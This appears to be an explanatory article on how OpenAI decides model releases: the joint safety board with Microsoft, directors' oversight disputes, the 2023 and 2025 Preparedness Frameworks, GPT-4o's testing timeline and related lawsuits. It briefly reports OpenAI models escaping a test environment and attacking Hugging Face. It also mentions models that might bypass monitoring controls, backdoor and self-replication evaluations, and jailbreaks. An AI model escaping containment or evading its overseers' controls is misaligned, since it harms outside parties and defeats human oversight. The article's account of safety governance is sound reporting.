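# Who can approve or block a model release at OpenAI: the Preparedness Framework and the board's Safety and Security Committee

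## How OpenAI decided on releases before December 2023

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that launched ChatGPT in November 2022, has to decide whether and when to release each model it builds, and with what protections. On 18 December 2023 it published the Preparedness Framework, its first written rules on who makes that decision when a model might contribute to a catastrophe, such as a large cyberattack or the making of a biological weapon. The framework divides the work among a testing team, a group of advisers, the chief executive and the board of directors. Before the framework, the arrangements were looser, and much of what outsiders know about them comes from former employees and directors who were unhappy with how they worked.

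A frontier model is one at or near the limit of what current AI systems can do. The leading example in 2023 was GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released that March. Deployment means making a model available for use. OpenAI can offer a model to the public through ChatGPT or to outside developers, who pay to build it into their own products. Microsoft, a major investor in the company, also builds OpenAI's models into its products, including the Bing search engine.

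An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as how much it helps someone planning a cyberattack. A system card is the public report on a model's safety tests that OpenAI normally issues at release. Government guidance on such testing was voluntary at the time. *How Do OpenAI's Efforts To Make GPT-4 "Safer" Stack Up*, from the Federation of American Scientists, compares OpenAI's work on GPT-4 with a risk management framework that NIST, the US standards agency, issued in January 2023.

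OpenAI started as a nonprofit research lab. By 2023 the nonprofit's board of directors controlled a for-profit subsidiary, part-owned by Microsoft, which built and sold the products. Sam Altman was chief executive and also a director. The business was very expensive to run, and Fortune (2023) described a growing tension between the nonprofit structure and the cost of staff and operations. The directors could dismiss Altman, but they could influence decisions about a particular model only if they heard about it in time. Several of the disputes below are about whether they did.

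Three teams at OpenAI worked on safety in 2023. Safety Systems dealt with abuse and risks of models already in use, Preparedness dealt with frontier models, and Superalignment dealt with future models more intelligent than people, according to SiliconANGLE's *New OpenAI safety team will have power to block high-risk developments* (2023).

### The joint board with Microsoft

Because Microsoft released OpenAI's models in its own products, the two companies ran a shared review body, the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft (2023) described in an update for the UK government's AI Safety Summit. The companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one had to go through review before its first release or before either company built it into something else. Staff documented for the board how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. These records covered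 adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave, and outside evaluations "as appropriate". The board's job also included finding out what the model could do, which Microsoft called capability discovery.

Microsoft then ran its own further review of the finished product, because some protections exist only in the product. Microsoft gives Bing Chat, which used GPT-4, as an example. Microsoft and OpenAI staff first worked together to test the model on its own by attacking it, and the chatbot then went through several rounds of attacks. Microsoft initially released Bing Chat as a limited preview, with filters on its output and a cap on conversation length.

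Microsoft said the board's processes dated from 2021 and had covered several frontier models, including GPT-4. It did not show how much power the board had. It named no members, gave no thresholds, and did not explain how the board reached decisions, whether a refusal would have bound either company, or whether the board had ever refused anything. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division until April 2024, said that safety protocols, including this board, rarely seemed to slow anything down, according to a June 2024 New York Times report reprinted by the NZ Herald.

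### The test in India

Kokotajlo's example was Microsoft's testing in India of a chatbot code-named Sydney, before the company launched the new Bing in early 2023. In February 2023, Microsoft said the tests had begun in late 2020 and used "earlier models", according to Semafor, which complained that the company had not initially disclosed the tests. One user, Deepa Gupta, had written on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022 that Sydney had called him "irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies in the post were genuine, but they resembled what other users got from Bing three months later.

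According to Kokotajlo, some OpenAI employees believed that the version of Bing that Microsoft was testing in India in 2022 contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He had heard that Microsoft did not first get approval from the Deployment Safety Board, and that the safety board did nothing to stop a wider rollout after it learned of the tests from reports of Bing acting strangely. Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw denied this, saying that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI model and that Microsoft first released GPT-4 technology in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it. OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held defended the company's safety record in general terms.

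The complaint looked weak at that point. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that it was Kokotajlo's only specific charge, that it rested on what some employees believed, and that Microsoft denied it.

In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. Madhyamam's summary of the part about India, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, reports that Microsoft ran GPT-4 in Bing there in 2022, bypassing its joint board with OpenAI and ignoring OpenAI's advice. Microsoft first denied that the model was GPT-4, then confirmed it. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, learned of the episode only after a board meeting. In May 2026 Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, testified in court that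 Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India before the joint board evaluated it, according to a summary by NeuronFeed.

Microsoft's confirmation is the strongest evidence, since Microsoft had the most reason to keep denying it. OpenAI's role is less clear. According to the New Yorker, OpenAI advised caution and Microsoft went ahead anyway. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* describes an earlier Wall Street Journal report that fits this account. The Journal found that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of a Bing chatbot that ran on the unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo also blamed the safety board for staying passive afterwards, though he was repeating what colleagues had told him. Shaw's mention of a "predecessor" does not quite match Microsoft's 2023 statement that the joint board itself had reviewed GPT-4. A change in the board's name or form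 would explain the difference.

In all of these accounts, the board could review a model only if someone brought the model to it. Microsoft already had GPT-4 and a search engine to put it in, and there is no sign that it faced any consequences for skipping the review.

### What the directors heard

OpenAI's directors did not know in advance that ChatGPT was being released, according to Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who sat on the board until November 2023. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said in a podcast interview in May 2024 (Fortune, 2024). She added that the directors took so long to act because Sam Altman, the chief executive, always had an innocent-sounding explanation when they raised a concern.

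Shivon Zilis, a director when ChatGPT came out, has since said much the same under oath. She testified in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, filed in 2024, claiming that the company had abandoned its charitable purpose. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in 2026. Zilis said the board "voiced extreme concern" over a launch "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Neither she nor Toner is a neutral witness, since Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, and Toner had helped to remove Altman, but their accounts agree even though they have no obvious common cause.

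OpenAI introduced ChatGPT as a free research preview, built on a model older than GPT-4, and few people foresaw what it would become. Executives could honestly have thought the release too minor to bring to the board, but leaving that judgment to them was a problem.

The complaint about GPT-4 is more serious because it concerns a false assurance, not just silence. According to a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, as summarized in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. In the New Yorker's slightly different account, as relayed by IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the most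 controversial features had no approval. The two versions may well go back to the same few people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Still, if Toner did ask for documents, they could settle the claim.

Directors had few other ways to check. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, Nathan, one of the outsiders OpenAI let test GPT-4 before release, describes a conversation with the board. He writes that the directors did not know about the model's jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and had not tried GPT-4 before its early release.

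The other dispute about the safety board concerns what Altman told Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023. In a sworn video deposition played at the Musk trial, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). ForkLog, in a report on the New Yorker's findings, identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. Harrison Dupré calls the body an internal safety board, presumably meaning the Deployment Safety Board.

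Murati's testimony calls for some caution because she now runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab. However, she also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification when they removed him. OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor of Musk's company xAI (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). The jury rejected Musk's claims (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but those claims concerned OpenAI's change into a for-profit business, so the verdict neither supports nor undermines Murati's testimony.

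Her testimony is about what Altman said to her, so it does not establish that GPT-4 Turbo was released without a review. It does suggest that in 2023 a model could be exempt and that lawyers might grant the exemption. It also suggests that the technology chief could hear of an exemption by word of mouth from the chief executive, which would make it easy to misstate, by mistake or deliberately.

According to ForkLog, one of the documents behind the New Yorker article contains a broader accusation that Altman builds structures that limit him on paper, then discards them when the time comes. The accusation comes from the people who wanted him gone. The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI adopted soon afterwards, also limits him on paper, so the years since 2023 are a fair test of the accusation.

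### The rules of December 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". After protests from staff, he returned within five days, and a new board of only three members took over (Thorbecke, *OpenAI says board has final say on safety of new AI models*). OpenAI published the Preparedness Framework less than four weeks after his return.

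Under the framework, the Preparedness team tests a model and writes up the results. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff reviews the reports, makes a recommendation, and sends the reports to the company's leadership and to the board at the same time. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then decides; the framework's term for this person is OpenAI Leadership. The directors hold "the right to reverse decisions", in the words of OpenAI's announcement as ETV Bharat quotes them. Both the rules and the company around them have changed since:

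- **December 2023:** OpenAI publishes the Preparedness Framework as a "beta" version.
- **May 2024:** The board forms a Safety and Security Committee, with Altman as one of its members, as Fortune (2024) reported.
- **September 2024:** The committee becomes independent of management under Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and gains the power to delay launches, according to Fortune (2024).
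- **April 2025:** OpenAI replaces the framework with Version 2.
- **October 2025:** OpenAI completes its conversion to a for-profit company, under agreements with state authorities.
- **May 2026:** Murati, Zilis and Campbell give their evidence in the Musk trial, and the jury finds for OpenAI.

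## What the Preparedness team measures and reports

Decisions under the 2023 framework start from a rating of how dangerous a model is, and the Preparedness team's job is to produce that rating. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) deals only with catastrophic risk, which the company defines as hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage, or death or severe harm to many people. The team rates each model in four tracked categories:

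- **Cybersecurity:** using a model to break into or disrupt computer systems.
- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (CBRN):** help with creating such weapons.
- **Persuasion:** content that changes what people believe or do.
- **Model autonomy:** a model acting on its own, for example by copying itself, acquiring resources or doing AI research.

The team also has to look for dangers outside the list, and can propose new categories. Each category has four levels: low, medium, high and critical. For cybersecurity they run roughly as follows:

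- **Low:** The model helps an attacker only with side jobs such as translation, and cannot carry out meaningful parts of an attack.
- **Medium:** The model makes skilled attackers much more productive, for example by making key tasks more than twice as fast.
- **High:** Without human help, the model can find and demonstrate valuable ways into well-defended systems, or it can run a whole operation from a detailed plan.
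- **Critical:** The model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in all software, or it can invent and carry out new attacks on well-defended systems from nothing more than a general goal.

In effect, the levels measure how much of the work a person still has to do. OpenAI said that the thresholds were speculative and that it expected to revise them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was glad to see the framework, but argued in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that the critical thresholds were too high and that a mistake there could be fatal. The cybersecurity definition supports his argument, since a model could be extremely dangerous without being able to break into all software. OpenAI later narrowed that wording to "many hardened real-world critical systems".

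### Testing with and without safeguards

A model that refuses dangerous requests looks safer in a test than it would in the hands of someone who can get around the refusals. The 2023 framework therefore has the team test the "worst known case". Testers write prompts that bring out the dangerous skill as well as they can, fine-tune the model (give it extra training) for the particular misuse, and leave all protections off. The tests can only cover techniques the testers know about. In one of OpenAI's two worked examples, the team discovers a much more effective way of prompting, and its new forecast is that the next model will reach the critical level in cybersecurity within six months.

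The team's scorecard has one column for the model's risk level without safeguards (pre-mitigation) and another for its risk level with them (post-mitigation). Testers run the same tests for both, on different versions of the model. If a model's pre-mitigation rating reaches "high", or OpenAI forecasts that it will, the company must protect the model more strongly against theft, because safeguards are of little use once someone has stolen it.

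OpenAI included a sample scorecard with invented ratings in the Preparedness Framework. The model scores medium in persuasion and autonomy before safeguards and low after them, and low in the other categories both times. One sample test compares trained biologists' performance on a weapons-related task when they use only a search engine and when they also use GPT. Another checks whether OpenAI employees would run code in which an internal copy of ChatGPT had hidden a backdoor. In the autonomy test, the model tries to buy server space and find freelance work. It can buy the server space before safeguards are applied but not afterwards.

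That last result shows that a safeguard gets credit only if the protected model does worse on the test. Some safeguards that OpenAI lists in the same document, such as releasing a model only to trusted users, would not change the model's test results.

### The two baselines

Two of the framework's three safety baselines depend on the ratings. OpenAI may deploy a model only if its post-mitigation score is medium or below, and may develop it further only if that score is high or below. The third baseline is the security requirement.

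Under the deployment rule, OpenAI can release a model with high-risk capabilities only after safeguards have reduced the risk to medium. If a model reaches critical risk, or OpenAI expects it to, the development rule pauses further development until safeguards have reduced the risk, although work that makes the model safer may continue.

A high score in one risk category after safeguards is enough to block a release. For example, OpenAI may not deploy a model that still scores high in persuasion, even if it scores low in cybersecurity, CBRN and autonomy. The company reasons that capabilities do not all improve at the same rate, so waiting for several to rise together would mean acting too late.

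In OpenAI's other worked example, the Preparedness team reports that a newly trained model scores high in persuasion before safeguards. The chair of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) accepts the evidence, the team and the SAG agree on a set of safeguards, and the company's leadership approves the plan. The directors receive the documents and do not overrule the decision. The team keeps testing until the model scores medium with the safeguards in place. The release goes ahead only after that result and, if OpenAI can find qualified auditors, an outside audit confirming it.

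The example also shows a weakness in the baselines. They restrict what leadership may do with a model officially rated high, but leadership also decides the rating, since changes to the scorecard go to the SAG and then to leadership. If the testers think a model is high and the chief executive thinks it is medium, the chief executive's view prevails unless the board steps in.

### Repeat tests and the monthly report

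Because a model's abilities change during training, the 2023 framework calls for tests before, during and after training, as often as needed to catch any significant change. The team must test again whenever "effective compute" more than doubles or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. OpenAI did not define effective compute, but the term usually means the computation that goes into a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. For example, five times as much computation with algorithms twice as efficient counts as a tenfold increase.

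If effective compute has grown tenfold since the last test, and each new round is triggered by a doubling from the test before it, three rounds are due, just after compute passes 2, 4 and 8 times its starting amount. A breakthrough or a surprising result would add more. But OpenAI did not say what the doubling is measured against. If it is measured against the previous model instead of the previous test, a company could argue that a single round satisfies the rule.

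The team sends a monthly report to the SAG, the company's leadership and the board. It covers the current scorecard, signs of new kinds of risk, forecasts of the ratings, whether the level definitions still make sense, and any protective steps the team suggests. In an emergency, the team can ask the SAG for a fast-track review.

The monthly report partly addresses the former directors' complaints, since the board gets it without having to ask. However, the SAG chair, leadership and the board can each change how often the report appears, and leadership appoints the chair. The reports are internal, so outsiders cannot check whether the directors received one every month.

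### OpenAI's scorecard for o1

The public can see the scorecard in a model's system card. In December 2024, OpenAI published a scorecard for o1, a model that works through a problem in many intermediate steps before it answers. The SAG rated o1 medium overall, with medium for CBRN and persuasion and low for cybersecurity and autonomy. In tests, o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, which meets the definition of medium, but it did not enable non-experts to create one. Its written arguments were about as persuasive as those of ordinary people, but not more persuasive than those of the best human writers.

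Out of caution, the SAG gave o1 the same ratings after safeguards as before them. OpenAI therefore released o1 at medium, the highest level its rules allowed, without having to show that any safeguard had lowered a score. When OpenAI explained its next set of rules, it wrote that it had so far considered its models safe to release because even the most advanced were not capable enough to pose severe risks without safeguards. By that account, the medium ceiling had not yet prevented the release of any model.

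OpenAI still listed both baselines as current in February 2025, when it reported on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit (OpenAI, 2025). It replaced them two months later.

### What changed in April 2025

Under the 2023 rules, changes to the framework go through the same approval process as other decisions, so the chief executive can approve a change to the limits on their own decisions, unless the board reverses it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published as Version 2 on 15 April, changed several of the 2023 rules.

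| | 2023 framework | 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked categories | Cybersecurity; CBRN; persuasion; model autonomy | Cybersecurity; biological and chemical; AI self-improvement |
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
| Condition for release | Post-mitigation score of medium or below | At High, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Testing of safeguards | Same capability tests on the protected model | Separate measures for each safeguard |
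| Main documents | Scorecard and monthly report | Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report |
| Retest when compute more than doubles | Yes | No such rule |

OpenAI said it dropped the low and medium levels because they played no operational part in its preparedness work. That is only partly convincing, since medium was the highest rating at which a model could be deployed. The lower levels also gave outsiders some warning that a model was getting close to high. For example, o1's scorecard showed a CBRN rating of medium, one step below high. Models below High now get no level.

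OpenAI's updated framework changed the standard of proof for releasing a model with high-risk abilities. The 2023 rules allowed release once safeguards had reduced the risk to a medium score on a scale that OpenAI had defined in advance. OpenAI now needs a judgment that the safeguards are sufficient. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) makes the change sound larger than it was by reporting that OpenAI would now consider releasing high-risk models with appropriate protections, where it had previously refused to release anything above medium.

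OpenAI had a good reason for the change. It called the old method of repeating the capability tests on the protected model "flawed". A model might refuse every question in a test and still fail against a new jailbreak, and the test doesn't measure whether the company would catch and ban a dangerous user. Under the 2025 framework, staff first work out how a particular release could lead to severe harm. They then choose safeguards for each route and decide how to measure each safeguard and what result is good enough. For example, they might measure refusals by how much effort expert attackers need to break them, and monitoring by how quickly staff respond to warnings.

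These findings go into a Safeguards Report, which also estimates the remaining risk and lists any important gaps in the evidence. A separate Capabilities Report covers what the model can do. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Capabilities Report is the old scorecard under a new name. Both reports go to the SAG.

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new structure more sensible and welcomed its attention to misaligned models (models that act against their developers' intentions) used inside the company. But it also noted that the sections on safeguards do not set a level of assurance, and concluded that the framework was not much of a commitment. This is the most serious of the objections for understanding what could stop a release, because OpenAI chooses both the measure and the passing mark for each safeguard, and can do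 so shortly before a launch. The old score was a worse measure of safety, but it was harder to adjust for a single release.

Under the 2025 framework, staff prepare a Capabilities Report before each covered deployment, meaning a release or internal use that must go through review. There is no longer a monthly report to the board. The directors can still ask for reports, and OpenAI promises them "visibility into processes", but the framework sets no fixed dates for reporting to them.

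#### The categories and their thresholds

OpenAI now tracks a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It split model autonomy, keeping self-improvement as a tracked category and moving other parts, such as self-replication, to a list of "research categories" that need more study. It also moved nuclear and radiological threats to that list, partly because much of the relevant knowledge is classified.

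OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, saying that persuasion does not fit the framework's definition of severe harm and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. The company now relies on rules against using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and on investigating misuse.

The first reason is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI's definition of severe harm is close to its 2023 definition of catastrophic risk. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In 2023 it described persuasion at the critical level as a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states. The new criteria probably explain more. Manipulation tends to work slowly, and a model's contribution to it is hard to determine, but OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion fails.

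Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn that the change was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and elsewhere, said it ignored the danger to children and to people in authoritarian countries. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke anonymously, thought terms of service were a reasonable way to handle the problem, since persuasion is vague and difficult to test before release. Persuasion is difficult to test, but OpenAI had given o1 a persuasion rating a few months earlier. Terms of service apply only once people are using a model, and under the 2025 framework a bad persuasion result is no longer a reason to hold back a launch.

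OpenAI also redefined the levels. In 2023, a model that would let anyone create a known CBRN threat was Critical. The 2025 definition of Critical no longer includes such a model, which would be High if the threat was biological or chemical, because High now covers an increase in existing dangers and Critical covers new kinds of danger. OpenAI could therefore keep developing a model that the old rules would have stopped until it had safeguards. In cybersecurity, by contrast, the narrower wording makes Critical easier to reach. GPT-6 Astra reached it in 2026, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), and OpenAI released the model with extra protections.

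Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies changing their standards just as their systems approach a particular risk. The timing supports the concern, since OpenAI wrote in the same document that its models would soon be able to create meaningful risks of severe harm. Some of the changes, however, made the rules stricter.

#### Fine-tuned models and competitors

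Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was happy that the company had updated the framework but accused it of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", because it no longer required tests on fine-tuned models. The 2025 framework still calls for testing a version of the model that rarely refuses, equipped with the best available tools. It mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what to do when users could fine-tune the model themselves, as they could if OpenAI released its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. OpenAI argues that tests should approximate what a real attacker could do. This is reasonable for a model that stays on OpenAI's servers, but someone who stole the weights could do the fine-tuning that the testers left out.

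The other change that drew criticism lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, took this to mean that nothing OpenAI promised about safety was "carved in stone". To lower its safeguards, OpenAI must confirm the facts, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The public announcement is the most useful of these conditions because outsiders can see whether it has happened, while the others depend mainly on OpenAI's own assessment.

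### Who has led the team

The first head of Preparedness was Aleksander Madry, a professor at MIT. When the framework came out, he told Axios, "We really need to have science" (*OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk*, 2023). OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning in July 2024 without a public announcement. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, and Tejal Patwardhan managed the day-to-day work, according to the newsletter Obsolete.

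Candela left the role around March 2025 to work on healthcare, calling himself an "intern". The news came out through his LinkedIn page one day before OpenAI published the 2025 framework, which does not mention a Preparedness team. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work and that the company had put all governance under the SAG, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal. OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness in December 2025, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’* (2025). After a gap of about ten months, it filled the role in February 2026 with Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic, as Noqta's *OpenAI Hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro as Head of Preparedness* (2026) reported.

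No public evidence connects the gap to a particular bad decision, but the gap coincided with a change in how the work was organised. In 2023 one team did the measuring and a separate group judged the results, so the head of Preparedness could report unwelcome findings to the board in the team's own monthly report. By April 2025, according to the spokesperson, Agarwal was responsible for all decisions about which safeguards were necessary and also chaired the group that advises on releases. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power. This is an anonymous opinion, but it suggests that losing him mattered more than the vacancy did.

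The organisation changed again in July 2026, when OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice president and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had closed the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denied this, saying that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The two sides agree that senior staff now handle these subjects separately, but disagree about whether those staff still form a team. OpenAI's statement did not name a head of Preparedness.

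Constantin worried that no single team now has a full view of the risks. This could matter because the risks interact. OpenAI wrote in the 2025 framework that a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to work alone for long periods might bypass the controls OpenAI uses to track every other risk. Something similar happened weeks before the reported closure, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Preparedness team still existed then, so having one team was not enough to prevent it.

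As recently as May 2026, when it published a companion document on legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, after the Hugging Face attack and early signs that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company was already rewriting the framework.

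## How much time testing got before launches

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the chief executive and the board all rely on test results, so the quality of a release decision depends on which tests staff have finished and checked by the launch date. Neither the 2023 nor the 2025 framework sets a minimum number of days for testing. Testers get the time between when a model is ready and the launch date OpenAI has picked, and that window has sometimes been about a week.

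### GPT-4o

GPT-4o, a model that works with text, images and sound, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply the 2023 framework. OpenAI presented it in a live webcast on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference.

The Washington Post published the first account of the testing that July, in a story the Sun Journal reprinted. Three people familiar with the matter told the Post that some members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry through the new tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. The Post withheld their names because they feared retaliation. It also did not describe their jobs, so readers cannot tell whether they ran the tests or heard about them from colleagues.

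The most informative account came from a representative of the Preparedness team, also unnamed, who was defending the company. He said that the evaluations took a single week and that this was enough time to complete them, but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed". The critics agree that the evaluations took a week, but dispute that this was enough.

The representative also said that he met company leaders in April, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and they agreed on a fallback plan. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. In the weeks before the launch, he said, the team did dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the SAG that there would be little time to analyse the results.

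The party is weak evidence, although it is the best-known detail of the story. Companies book parties in advance, employees expected the model to pass, and the fallback plan meant there would be something to launch even if the model failed. That plan was sensible because a bad result would not have forced anyone to choose between safety and the launch date, but it only worked if the bad result arrived before 13 May.

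#### The nine days and the persuasion result

In late September 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that researchers had nine days for the safety evaluations. They worked 20 hours a day and had no time to double-check their results, according to Beebom's summary of the article. Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled*, gave a fuller account in Fortune. They confirmed parts of the Journal's timeline with several anonymous sources of their own, some of whom may also have spoken to the Journal. The gap between one week and nine days is small and could come from counting different tasks.

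One of Fortune's sources said that safety teams pleaded with Murati for more time. She had delayed earlier launches at their request, sometimes against the commercial teams' wishes, but this time she said the date could not change. The source said that by launch the testing was not entirely finished or verified, and the safety team had only a preliminary assessment that GPT-4o was safe to release. This conflicts with the Preparedness representative's statement that a week was enough to complete the tests. Both accounts could be roughly right if the team had run the tests but not checked them.

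According to the same source, a safety researcher found after the launch that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion and told colleagues that it might be "high". A high score after safeguards would have ruled out the release under the 2023 framework. The Journal also reported the finding, and Beebom's summary adds that researchers worked on a fix after the release.

OpenAI denied rushing. It told Fortune that it had "followed a deliberate and empirical safety process", that GPT-4o's persuasion rating was medium, and that the higher results came from a flaw in the later tests. It also said that hundreds of millions of people had used the model safely. In July its spokesperson Lindsey Held had told the Post that the company "didn't cut corners", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful and promised more time in future.

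The explanation that the test was flawed is plausible, since persuasion is hard to measure and two reasonable methods can give different results. But OpenAI published neither the higher result nor a description of the flaw, so outsiders can't check it. The argument that people have used the model safely is much weaker, because a model that shifted many people's opinions slightly would leave no visible trace. The timing is a problem even if OpenAI is right. The high result came after the 13 May release, so the model stayed on sale while staff worked out whether the result was real. If it had come earlier, OpenAI would have had to find the flaw before releasing the model.

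#### The August scorecard

OpenAI published its scorecard for GPT-4o on 8 August 2024, almost three months after the launch. At launch it had said only that the model did not score above medium in any category. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the SAG recommended ratings of low for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy, and "borderline medium" for persuasion. The overall rating was medium because the highest category rating determines the overall one.

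Extra days of testing would probably not have changed GPT-4o's low ratings. In the cybersecurity test, it had ten attempts at each of 172 hacking exercises. It solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level. In 100 trials, it never completed the full task of copying itself and acquiring resources.

Persuasion was closer to a boundary between risk levels. The testers compared articles and chatbot conversations from GPT-4o with articles by professional writers, and measured how much each changed people's opinions on political topics. GPT-4o was no more persuasive overall, but it beat the human writers in three of twelve comparisons, which put it just over the line from low to medium risk. If a later test really indicated high risk, then OpenAI had two results one level apart for the same model, and the researchers would have needed more time than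 they had to find out why.

OpenAI wrote that it had tested the model throughout development, "including a final sweep before model launch". It did not date the individual tests, so it is unclear which of them the SAG had seen by 13 May. The section on persuasion does not mention a higher result or a faulty method.

Working longer hours also cannot speed up some tests. For the voice version of GPT-4o, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people and asked for their opinions again a week later to see whether any effect had lasted, so the study had to take more than a week. OpenAI had time for this because it first released GPT-4o with text output only and held voice back for more work. Releasing a model in stages allows more time to test the later parts, but not the parts released first.

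The tests were therefore thin on persuasion and solid elsewhere. The SAG had little time to give advice, and OpenAI has not disclosed what the group recommended before the launch. The larger failure was that leaders set the date before the results existed and, by Fortune's account, refused to move it when the testers asked. There was little oversight to correct this. The board did not form its Safety and Security Committee until later that month, and no public account shows whether the directors saw the results before the webcast.

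### What the lawsuits allege

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in 2025 over the death of their teenage son Adam, who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide. They allege that Altman moved up GPT-4o's launch to compete with Google, and that this "made proper safety testing impossible" (Los Angeles Times, 2025). According to PPC Land's account of the complaint, they allege that the earlier launch cut months of planned evaluation to seven days.

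Two complaints in other cases, both from June 2026, similarly allege that Altman "personally overruled his safety team": *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026).

These are allegations. On the length of testing, both complaints of June 2026 repeat the Post, quoting an unnamed person's remark to the newspaper about the party. The claim that Altman personally overruled the team goes beyond Fortune's report that Murati turned down the request for more time, though she may have been passing on his decision. The word "months" also needs support, because neither the Post nor Fortune reported a plan for months of testing, and the Preparedness representative knew by April that time would be tight.

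The plaintiffs also treat two kinds of testing as one. The week that the Post described was for the Preparedness tests, which cover only catastrophic risks, so even several months of them would not have shown how GPT-4o responds to a suicidal teenager. OpenAI had other testers for ordinary harms. More than 100 outside red teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, began work in early March 2024. Self-harm was one of their subjects, although much of their effort went into the voice features. To connect the short week of Preparedness testing to the deaths, the plaintiffs would need to show that OpenAI also cut the testing for ordinary harms.

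Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted eight new complaints from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs in a single week of October 2026. The Musk trial produced sworn testimony about release decisions, and any of the new cases could bring out OpenAI's records of what it tested and when.

### The dispute over o1

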